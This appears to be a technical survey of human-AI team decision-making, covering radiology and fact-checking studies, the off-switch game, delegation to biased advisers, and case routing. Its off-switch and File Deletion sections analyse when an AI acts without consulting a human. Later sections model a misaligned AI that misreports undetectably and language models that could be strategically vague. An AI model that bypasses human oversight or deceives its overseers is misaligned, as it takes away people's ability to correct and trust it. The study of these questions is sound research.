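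| | q = 0.5 | q = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared forecast | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Separate forecasts, no communication | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Separate forecasts, pooled | 2.67 | 0.89 |

When q is positive, extra nurses are more useful with extra beds, so it helps if each member can predict what the other will do, which a shared forecast makes possible. When q is negative, nurses and beds partly replace each other, and a shared forecast leads both members to overreact to the same error. If the members can pool their information, separate forecasts are better in both cases.

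An AI that only advises is closest to the last row, because the doctor acts after receiving its advice. For a given accuracy, its information should overlap with hers as little as possible. But if the AI acts on its own and its actions must fit with hers, there is a reason for it to use the information she uses.

### Measuring information that people don't use

Nobody can count a real doctor's cues, so Guo and colleagues treat her decisions as a signal of the information she uses. If she uses a piece of information, it should affect what she decides. They calculate how well an ideal decision maker could do after seeing only her decisions, and how well after seeing the AI's predictions too. The difference is the value of the information in the AI's predictions that her decisions don't already reflect. That information can include some that she had but failed to use.

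The researchers applied this method to 12,229 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using blood tests to establish which patients had heart problems. The five AI models had similar accuracy, with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.80. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. Each model added at least 20% of the total available value to what the radiologists' reports provided, and the reports also added something to every model. One model was at least as informative as the others for every balance of false alarms and missed cases that the researchers tried, so a hospital could choose it without first agreeing on that balance. The 20% is probably too high, because the method reduced each written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", which discards some of what the radiologists knew.

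In another dataset, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Their initial judgments contained about 15% of the available value, and the AI's predictions contained about 65%. After people saw the predictions, their answers contained only about 30%, although they could have reached about 65% by copying the AI.

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment with two AIs of nearly equal accuracy that differed in how much their information overlapped with people's. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices from six features, two of which were unlabeled and rescaled so that people couldn't tell what they meant. One AI had learned from all six features, with noise added to keep it from being more accurate. The other had learned only from the four that people understood. Participants' average percentage error fell by 6.3 points with the first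 AI and 5.7 with the second. This supports the theory, but the difference is small.

The unused value that Guo and colleagues calculated is a loose guide to actual improvement. Across four judgment tasks in an older dataset, the reduction in squared error was only 12% to 37% of that value. The task about cities had the least unused value but improved more than a task about census data.

### The realized gain

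The first section split the benefit of an AI's help into the marginal value of its information and a penalty for misusing it. For squared error, the proof is short. The doctor's error is the error of the best possible estimate plus the distance between that estimate and hers. The error of the best estimate must be uncorrelated with anything she could calculate from H and A, because otherwise that calculation would improve the estimate. So when one squares the sum and takes the average, the cross term disappears. This gives the identity that Amin and colleagues prove:

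realized gain = v(A|H) − penalty for misuse

The penalty is the average squared distance between her estimate and the best one. A similar formula holds for all Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error and cross-entropy.

By the same reasoning, the doctor with the AI improves on the AI alone by v(H|A), the marginal value of *her* information, minus the same penalty. So a doctor can gain from an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone.

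The identity assumes that the doctor makes perfect use of her own information when she works alone. Real doctors don't, so an AI can also help by correcting mistakes that aren't caused by missing information.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*Correlation neglect* means treating overlapping evidence as independent. For example, a doctor might take the AI's agreement as confirmation of her diagnosis when both relied on the same shadow on an X-ray.

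In the cue model, such a doctor knows how precise each estimate is and weights it accordingly. Let T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A. She gives the prior a weight of τ₀/T, her own estimate τ_H/T and the AI's τ_A/T, which would be right if the estimates were independent. The variances of the three errors, multiplied by the squares of these weights, add up to T/T². But the overlap gives the errors in her estimate and the AI's a covariance of λ/τ_H, which adds 2λτ_A/T². Her expected loss is therefore

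1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

With τ₀ and τ_H equal to 1 and an overlap of 0.67, the losses are as follows.

| AI's precision | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI, perfect use | Doctor with AI, correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.491 | 0.511 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.482 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.438 | 0.470 |

The weak AI increases the doctor's loss. Its information could have reduced her loss by 0.009, but counting the old cues twice adds 0.020. An AI as precise as she is reduces her loss by 0.018 out of a possible 0.045. The most precise AI in the table also helps her, but it would do better alone than the two do together.

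The AI starts to help when its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.68 here. If less than half of its information overlaps with the human's, even a very weak AI helps. Above a precision of about 1.10, the AI does better alone, so the two should work together only within a narrow range. That range disappears when the overlap exceeds 0.75.

In this model, a doctor who used the information perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, so the only reason to replace her is her own mistake in using it. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AIs keep improving and people's use of them doesn't. That condition is far from certain, and the result also requires some overlap between the doctor's information and the AI's. Without overlap, she has nothing to count twice and always adds something.

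A second mistake can partly cancel the first. Suppose the doctor also gives the AI only a quarter of the weight its precision justifies. Her loss falls from 0.511 to 0.492 with the weak AI, and from 0.482 to 0.474 with the AI as precise as she is. In both cases, persuading her to give the AI its full weight would make her decisions worse, unless she also learned to allow for the overlap.

### Radiologists

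Professional radiologists seem to make both mistakes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the latest version of the 2023 study mentioned in the first section, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist assessed some cases with only the X-ray, and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both added. The AI had learned only from X-rays, so it lacked the information in the history. The researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

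The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and the best combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between its probabilities and theirs shrank by 18%, but on average their answers moved no closer to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the clinical history brought their answers 4% closer.

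Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI improved radiologists' assessments when it was confident that a condition was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain. It also worsened the assessments of radiologists who, without it, had been confident that the condition was absent. These losses could not have occurred if the radiologists had used the predictions well.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers fitted an equation to the radiologists' log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p). The equation adds b times the evidence from the AI to d times the radiologist's own log-odds. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b = d = 1. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight relative to their own judgment. The equation also fitted best when it treated the AI's evidence as independent of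 what the radiologist had already seen, a general form of correlation neglect.

This neglect can even make someone revise in the wrong direction. Suppose an AI gives a 30% probability for a condition that few patients have. Taken alone, this is a reason to suspect the condition. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow that usually leads the AI to give 60%, then 30% is a reason to doubt the diagnosis. According to the researchers' model, the correct revision and the naive one went in opposite directions in 22.5% of the assessments. In these, the AI moved radiologists' probabilities 0.042 further from the specialists' verdict, whereas perfect use would have brought them 0.085 closer. Averaged over all the assessments, perfect use would have reduced the distance by about 0.08, a large improvement on the typical distance of 0.22, but the radiologists achieved essentially none of it.

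The specialists' opinion, which serves as the standard, can be wrong, so a radiologist who disagrees with it may be right. However, the main results held when the standard was built in several other ways, including one that kept only the cases on which the specialists were clear. Kovach and colleagues also found evidence in their own experiment that people give an AI's advice too little weight.

### Fact-checkers

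In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised 2026) used a task in which people and the AI had much less information in common. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. The correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. The first stage of the experiment had 1,501 participants, and a second stage then tested different ways of using the AI.

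In the second stage, people were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's assessments and 72.3% with them. The AI helped on average, unlike in the radiology experiment. The cue model predicts this when overlap is low. However, the two experiments also differ in many other ways, and the fact-checkers were laypeople with more to gain.

People still didn't use the AI well. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. When its estimated probability that a statement was true was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to copy it. When it was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, so they did have something to add. The best combination of people's answers with the AI's assessments would have been right an estimated 75.3% of the time. That is about 2 points better than people achieved with the same assessments, while having the AI at all improved their accuracy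 by 3.5 points.

The misuse appears to have a different cause than in radiology. People gave the AI about the right weight but gave their own information too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. If that is the cause, telling users how often they are wrong would help more than telling them how accurate the AI is. This explanation is less certain than the accuracy figures because it depends on assumptions about what each participant privately knew.

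People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI rated it equally likely to be true or false. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this reduced effort only slightly lowered the quality of people's own information, so it explains only a small part of the shortfall.

The AIs in these two experiments are now old. The radiology model dates from 2019, and the fact-checking took place in 2024. The researchers recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and found that the best arrangement of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They didn't test this with new participants, but assumed that people respond to a stated probability in the same way whichever model produced it. If so, people would now add almost nothing to the AI's accuracy, at least when laypeople check facts in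 an encyclopedia.

### Other tasks and real hospitals

These results fit the wider pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Heydari (2026) summarizes in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*. People with an AI did substantially better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was the better one, this means that people's misuse of the AI lowered performance more than their own information raised it. Results varied considerably between tasks, and the experiments all predate current models.

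Experiments last a few hours or weeks, and people may learn with longer practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Each radiologist also handled nearly twice as many scans per month, with no change in patients' mortality.

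The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have started checking it less carefully. Agreeing with the AI doesn't show that they were accurate, and mortality is too crude a measure to reveal a modest change in the number of missed clots. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, provides clearer evidence about patients. In Heydari's summary, the AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them detect cancers. This reduced the reading work by 44% compared with using two radiologists and no AI. A follow-up found that screening with the AI detected a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. The trial shows that a hospital can benefit from an AI even if doctors use its advice imperfectly, but it can't separate the effect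 of the advice from the effect of changing how many radiologists read each scan.

### Reducing the penalty

General training doesn't seem to be enough. Participants in the radiology experiment watched a video about the AI, saw how accurate it was for various conditions, studied fifty examples of its output and had to answer questions correctly before they could start. About 60% had used AI in radiology before. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference. None of this taught them to recognize when the AI's evidence repeated their own, so we can't tell from this experiment whether more specific training would work.

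Explanations of an AI's recommendations have a mixed record. Heydari cites a 2021 study in which explanations made people accept more recommendations without making them better at telling good ones from bad. Interfaces that force people to think before accepting a recommendation have reduced overreliance, but they require more effort. In the house-price experiment, Guo and colleagues tested a standard explanation that lists how much each feature moved the AI's prediction. When the AI had learned from all six features, people's error fell by 5.2 points with this explanation and by 6.5 points with no explanation. Error fell by 7.1 points with a version that also highlighted where the AI's prediction contained information that people's estimates lacked. This version was clearly better than the standard explanation, but its advantage over no explanation could be due to chance.

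In the fact-checking experiment, people did about as well when the AI gave only one of three probabilities, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true", as when it gave its exact assessment.

Changing the *content* of the report looks more promising in theory. In the cue model, suppose an AI with a precision of 1 and an overlap of 0.67 reports only the average of the cues the doctor hasn't seen. A doctor who treats this report as independent of her own information is now right to do so. Her loss falls from 0.482 to 0.429, lower than even perfect use of the ordinary report could achieve. The weak AI that harmed her would now help, reducing her loss from 0.500 alone to 0.476. Amin and colleagues recommend something similar, training AIs to predict what people miss. But the AI or its developers would have to know what the doctor has already seen.

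A design that works well now may also reduce what people know later. In a field experiment that Heydari describes, students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it, but worse than a control group once they lost it. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance from teachers, largely avoided this. A hospital that wants its doctors to keep adding their own information would therefore need to test them occasionally without the AI.

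## Giving the decision to the better-informed member

In most of the experiments just described, the AI gave advice and a person decided. A hospital could instead let one member decide without the other reviewing the choice. This would save time spent on messages and avoid the mistakes people make when they combine evidence. Giving the decision to the better-informed member is right if "better informed" has a strict meaning and both members want the same thing.

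### What "better informed" has to mean

Suppose the doctor examines a scan at full resolution, while the AI receives only a compressed copy. Neither knows for certain whether the patient is ill. But the doctor has all the information the AI has, so she can decide alone without making the team's result worse.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, state the general condition. The AI's information is *redundant* if it says nothing about the state beyond what the doctor's observation already says:

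P(s | y₁, y₂) = P(s | y₁)

The best action for someone with both observations depends only on how likely each state is given those observations. If the AI's information is redundant, the doctor's observation alone gives the same probabilities, so she can find the best action without hearing from the AI. She does as well as the pair would by pooling their information, and no arrangement can do better. If the doctor's information is redundant instead, the AI can decide alone.

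If each member knows something the other doesn't, letting one decide alone loses whatever the other's information would have added. The team can lose something even when the more accurate member decides. In the cue model of the previous section, the most precise AI is more accurate than the doctor, but letting it decide alone is 0.017 worse than using both members' information perfectly. Delegating to the AI may still be a good choice, since a doctor who counts the shared evidence twice does worse with the AI's help than the AI does alone.

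Even without redundancy, delegation loses nothing if the silent member's information never changes which action is best. Whether that holds depends on the payoff, since a sign too weak to justify an operation may still justify a blood test. With redundancy, delegation loses nothing whatever the payoff is.

The condition assumes that people can work out everything their data imply. If that were true, an AI's reading of an X-ray would be redundant for a radiologist who has the same X-ray. But in the radiology experiment, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. For real people, one therefore has to apply the condition to what each member infers from the data.

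### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known model of a human and a robot, has redundant information built into it. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot shares her goal but is unsure what U is, while she knows U.

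Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 9 − 2 = 7. If it waits, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average rises to 9. The difference of 2 is the average harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, however confident the robot is. Waiting is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. They compare this result to the theorem that free information never hurts a single decision maker, because the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive.

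The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting earns 9 − 11e, which is more than 7 only if e is below about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that she errs less often when more is at stake. They similarly find that the robot's reason to wait grows with its uncertainty and shrinks with the human's error rate. Their example of a human who shouldn't have the switch is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that with a fallible human, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

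In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that the human may know a key fact that the robot doesn't, which gives the robot another reason to wait. The game leaves out the case in which the robot also knows something that the human doesn't.

### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues add that case. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files, and an AI has obtained code to do it. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has checked the code and knows whether it is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code earns 0, and running it earns the following.

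| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system. Legacy code on the newer system just fails to delete the files.

If the AI decides alone, it must choose based only on the column. Running legacy code earns an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the AI runs it. Running modern code earns an average of (−5 + 5)/2 = 0, so it makes no difference whether the AI runs it. Since each kind of code comes up half the time, the expected payoff is 0.5.

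If the human decides everything, she must do so knowing only the row. On version 1.0, running the code earns (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it earns (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. Overall, the expected payoff is 1.

With both facts, the pair would run the code only in the two cells where it works, and would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The marginal value of the AI's information is 2 − 1 = 1, and that of the human's is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The human is the better sole decider, but neither member's information is redundant, so the pair earns less when either member decides alone than when they use both facts.

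Without messages, the team does best when the AI runs legacy code immediately and asks the human about modern code, which she approves only on version 2.0. They then run the code in every cell except the one where it would crash the computer, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Neither member has learned the other's fact, but the AI can tell when the human's fact matters most.

| Arrangement | Expected payoff |
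|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 0.50 |
| Human decides everything | 1.00 |
| AI runs legacy code and asks about modern code | 1.75 |
| Pooling | 2.00 |

So under the best pair of rules, the AI sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational human who wants the same thing. This can't happen in the original off-switch game, because the human there already knows everything relevant that the robot knows. If the AI in the File Deletion Game could tell the human which code it had, its information would become redundant too. It could then always leave the decision to her, and the two of them would earn 2.

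### What the human learns from being asked

In the best arrangement, the human can infer from the AI's question that the code she is asked about is modern. In this game, she would make the same choices whether or not she noticed this.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that plans to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect a damaged bracket that the human operator can't see from the floor. The plan is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, which happens 30% of the time. On average the plan is worth 49, so an operator who treats the robot's question as routine will approve it. Asking lowers the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change the decision, so the robot doesn't ask even when the shelf is damaged, and the load falls.

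If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage, the operator stops the plan whenever the robot asks. The robot isn't sure that the operator minds about falling loads, but even if the chance that she does is only 50%, the pair gains an average of 0.3 × (420 − 100) = 96 per plan. An operator who ignores what the question means would intervene only if she already thought the chance of damage was above 34%. Tong shows that repeated accidents can eventually teach her to intervene, but telling her what a question means is much quicker and safer.

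Garber and colleagues also study humans who ignore what a question implies, and find that giving such a human more information can lower the team's payoff. The first section's guarantee that better information never hurts a team doesn't apply here, because it holds only when the members use jointly optimal rules.

### More information can mean fewer questions

Garber and colleagues show that an AI does not always ask more often when the human is better informed, even though her answers are then worth more. In a variant of their game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is of type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

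| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. The AI's best rule is to ask every time. The human agrees only on version 2.0, and the pair earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Suppose she can now see the full version number. If the AI still always asks, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on the other two versions, and the payoff rises to 7/6. The pair does better if the AI runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. She gives the same answers, but they now avoid only the −5 cell, and the payoff is 8/6. The extra 1/6 comes from the +1 for type A on version 1.0, which they miss when the AI asks about both types because she has to refuse on 1.0 to avoid the −5 for type B.

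With the new information, the pair could avoid exactly one bad case, but only if the AI handled the neighbouring case itself. Garber and colleagues say that new information generally lets the pair take the action in new combinations of cases, and the best of these may require more questions or fewer. For the same reason, giving the AI less information can also make it ask less often.

Limited messages can have the same effect. In an example with invented numbers, there are three versions and three types of code, all nine combinations are equally likely, and the AI again sees the type.

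| | Type X | Type Y | Type Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 4 | 10 | −2 |
| Version 2 | 4 | −2 | 10 |
| Version 3 | −1 | −20 | −20 |

Without messages, the AI should always ask, and the human should agree on versions 1 and 2. The pair then earns 24/9, or about 2.67. If the AI can attach one of two labels to its question, the pair does best by using the labels to tell types Y and Z apart, so that the human agrees to Y only on version 1 and to Z only on version 2. That leaves no label for type X, so the AI runs it without asking, and the pair earns 27/9, or 3. If the AI had to ask every time with only two labels, the pair could earn at most 26/9. With a third label, the AI can go back to always asking, and the pair earns 28/9. Garber and colleagues prove that for a message system of any size, there is a game in which adding one message takes the AI from always asking to almost never asking.

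### Payoff and deference

In all these games, the team gets a higher payoff from the arrangement with fewer questions. One reason to object to it, according to Garber and colleagues, is that the payoff in a model may not capture everything the human cares about. If it doesn't, designers may have to trade off maximizing the payoff against keeping an AI that reliably defers to her.

In the File Deletion Game, an AI that must always ask earns the pair 1 instead of 1.75. The two arrangements differ in only one cell, legacy code on version 1.0, where the AI would run the code and the human would refuse. If the payoff there really is +3, her refusal loses it. But if the code also deletes a photograph she wanted to keep, and the payoff left out photographs, the true value of that cell might be −2. Dividing the cases between them would then earn 0.5, while always asking would still earn 1. Always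 asking therefore protects against mistakes in the payoff, but it is worthwhile only if such mistakes are likely in the cases where the AI would otherwise act alone.

These results describe the best possible pairs of rules for a single round in which asking questions carries no penalty and the human is rational. Garber and colleagues leave open how often games like their examples arise in practice.

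### When the AI wants something slightly different

An error in the payoff can make the members' goals differ. Economists have studied a simpler case in detail, in which the better-informed member has a known bias. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) contrasts this case with team theory, where messages are incomplete because they take time and effort. When goals differ, messages can be incomplete because the sender gains by distorting them.

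The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose the best dose of a drug for a patient is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the AI knows θ. The doctor's loss is the squared distance between the dose given and θ. The AI's loss is the squared distance between the dose given and θ + b, so it always prefers a dose b above θ.

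If the doctor delegates, the AI gives θ + b and she loses b². If she ignores the AI, her best choice is 1/2, and her average loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the AI only advises and the doctor believes every number it reports, it will report θ + b. If she then subtracts b, it will report θ + 2b, and so on. Exact reports therefore can't last when each side anticipates the other, but vague ones can. Sobel and Crawford prove that in equilibrium the AI in effect reports only which of several intervals contains θ, and the doctor chooses the dose at the middle of that interval. When θ is at the boundary between two intervals, the AI must be indifferent between the two resulting doses, so the dose it wants must lie halfway between them. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b.

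With b = 0.1, only two intervals fit between 0 and 1, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7, because the lengths of three would add up to at least 1.2. Guessing the middle of an interval of length ℓ gives an average squared error of ℓ²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The doctor's average loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.01 if she delegates. With b = 0.3, not even two intervals fit, so she learns nothing from the AI's advice.

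| Bias b | Delegation | Best equilibrium advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With N intervals, the loss from advice is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

When N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², so in this example delegation beats advice whenever advice conveys any information. Delegation remains better than no advice until b reaches about 0.289, where b² equals 1/12.

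Delegation does so well with a small bias because the loss from it shrinks with the square of b, while the loss from advice is roughly b/3. At b = 0.01, the loss from advice is about 33 times as large. A doctor who keeps the decision to protect herself from a small bias therefore loses far more through vague advice than she would have lost through the bias. When the bias is large, the advice is useless, but delegating is still worse than deciding without the information. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) proves more generally that delegation is better as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

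Dessein finds that keeping a veto over a biased agent usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict between them is extreme. This is probably because an agent who needs approval makes proposals that are likely to pass, and these reveal less of what it knows. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the right to stop the robot never does harm.

In this comparison, the doctor knows nothing herself. Suppose instead that the best dose is θ + z, where only she knows z, which is independent of θ and averages zero. If she takes the AI's advice, she can add z to the dose, and her loss stays at 0.031 when b = 0.1. If she delegates, the AI doesn't know z, so the variance of z is added to her loss of 0.01. Once that variance exceeds about 0.021, she should keep the decision, even though the AI's bias is small.

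### Limits on what the AI may choose

If the AI always wants too high a dose, the doctor can also let it choose any dose up to a cap. A lower cap prevents some overdoses but makes the dose too low for patients who need a lot. The best cap is 1 − b, which gives her a loss of b² − 4b³/3. For b = 0.1 this is 0.0087, only slightly better than free delegation. For b = 0.3 it is 0.054, much better than either free delegation or deciding without advice. A large bias is therefore a good reason to restrict the AI, but not always a reason to take the decision away.

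Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested whether people exclude some options when they delegate a decision. In their laboratory experiment, a manager and a worker faced a choice among three projects, A, B and C, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager wanted A, the worker wanted C, and B was a compromise. The manager could let the worker choose, with or without excluding some projects, or could decide after receiving a message from the worker.

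If the chance of conflict is 40%, full delegation earns the manager 60 points on average. Excluding C raises this to 70, because the worker then chooses the compromise when the two disagree. Allowing only A earns the manager 64. In the experiment, managers who delegated restricted workers more when conflict was more likely. But many kept the decision and relied on messages, and how often they did so was not clearly related to the chance of conflict. These messages were also more informative than the simplest equilibria predict. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. People may therefore lose less by keeping the decision than the table of losses above implies.

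Biased advisers seem to be even more informative when they are language models. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the role of the AI in Sobel and Crawford's game, with biases of up to 0.12. The models typically reported θ + b. A reader who knew b could subtract it and recover θ almost exactly, so advice would beat delegation at every bias above zero. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

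This is weak evidence that real AI advisers will be so easy to correct. The reader in the study was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's past messages, and with such a reader, vagueness would have left the models worse off than openness did. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the reasoning models often stated the correct intervals. They could therefore be strategically vague, and might be when it benefited them. Also, a user can subtract a bias only if she knows how large it is.

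### An AI whose bias is unknown

A doctor who doesn't know b expects to lose the average of b² if she delegates, so she can lose a lot even when the average bias is zero. If b is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3, she loses 0.09, which is more than if she had decided without advice. Large biases can dominate this average even when they are unlikely.

In an extreme case, the AI is either perfectly aligned or chooses the worst dose it can between 0 and 1. The doctor's average loss from delegating is zero if the AI is aligned and 7/12 if it is hostile. She loses an average of 1/12 (about 0.083) by deciding alone, so she should delegate without limits only if she is more than 6/7 (about 86%) sure that the AI is aligned. If she is 80% sure, she loses an average of 0.117 by delegating without limits, but only 0.0625 if she restricts the AI to doses between 0.25 and 0.75, which is less than she loses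 by deciding alone. The limits help even though she doesn't know in which direction a hostile AI would err.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a similar choice, but their designer controls what the AI learns about each patient. The designer knows what share of patients need a treatment. She gains 1 for each patient treated correctly and loses 1 for each treated needlessly. The AI reports how some new attribute relates to the need for treatment, and its report must fit the known share.

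Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, an aligned AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI could report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. The designer can't detect the lie, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the known share. The designer then treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. If these are the only two possibilities, using the AI is worthwhile only if the chance that it is aligned is above 60%.

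Knowing the overall share of patients who need treatment sometimes limits the damage a misaligned AI can do. If that share is 25% and the two groups contain 25% and 75% of patients, the AI can't claim that more than a third of the larger group need treatment. That is too few to justify treating the larger group, so the AI can cause needless treatment only in the smaller one. The designer can limit the damage further by giving the AI an attribute that picks out only 1% of patients, because its reports can then cause needless treatment of at most 1%. But an aligned AI can then help only that 1%.

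More information thus makes an aligned AI more useful and a misaligned one more dangerous, so when alignment is in doubt, superior information alone is not enough reason to delegate. A more precise forecast from an AI assistant can also make workers' own reports less truthful, as *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) shows in a model of two workers whose interests differ from each other's and from their firm's.

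All these calculations depend on people's estimates of how likely and how severe misalignment is, and both estimates may be wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who overestimate how close an AI's preferences are to their own, and shows that some of them delegate when a correctly informed person never would. In the dose example, a doctor who believes the bias is 0.2 when it is 0.4 expects to lose 0.04 by delegating, so she delegates. She actually loses 0.16, about twice what she would have lost by ignoring the AI.

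## Deciding case by case who acts

A hospital can let the doctor decide for some patients and the AI for others, but then someone has to sort the patients. Sorting is also a decision, so informational feasibility applies to it. If two patients look the same to the sorter, the sorter must send both to the same team member, even if the doctor would do better with one and the AI with the other.

Either the human or the AI can decide who handles each case. A driver, for example, may switch on a car's self-driving system on the motorway and take the wheel in town. A website's AI filter may remove obviously forbidden posts and send doubtful ones to a human moderator.

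### When the human hands cases to the AI

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a case as a list of yes-or-no features, some of which the human sees and some of which the machine sees. Each treats cases that look alike as the same, and a group of such cases is called a category. The right action in each case is a number, and the loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the right one. For each of her categories, the human knows her own average loss and the machine's. She hands over the category if the machine's loss is lower, and the machine then acts without review. A designer has chosen in advance what the machine does in each of its categories.

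Suppose a doctor and an AI choose doses of a drug. Only the doctor knows whether a patient's kidneys are healthy, and only the AI knows whether the patient has a certain genetic variant. The four kinds of patient are equally common, and these (invented) doses are right for them.

| | No variant | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 0 | 10 |
| Damaged kidneys | 6 | 6 |

On her own, the doctor would give 5 to patients with healthy kidneys, for a loss of 25, and 6 to the others, for a loss of 0.

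The most accurate machine gives the average of the right doses in each column, which is 3 without the variant and 8 with it. It is wrong by 3 in the first column and by 2 in the second, so its average loss is (9 + 9 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6.5. Its average loss is also 6.5 within each row. The doctor therefore hands over the patients with healthy kidneys and keeps the others, for whom the doctor's loss is 0. The team's average loss is (6.5 + 0)/2 = 3.25.

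Now suppose the machine gives 0 and 10 instead. It is always right about patients with healthy kidneys and wrong by 6 or 4 about the others. Its loss is 26 in the second row and 13 overall, twice that of the first machine. But the doctor never gives it a patient from the second row, so the team's loss is 0.

| Machine's doses | Machine alone | Healthy kidneys | Damaged kidneys | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
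| 3 and 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| 0 and 10 | 13 | 0 | 26 | 0 |

The second machine can't observe a patient's kidneys, but its designer knew that it would receive only patients with healthy kidneys. Handing over a patient therefore conveys the doctor's information without any message. In this case, the doctor and the machine do as well as if they had pooled all their information.

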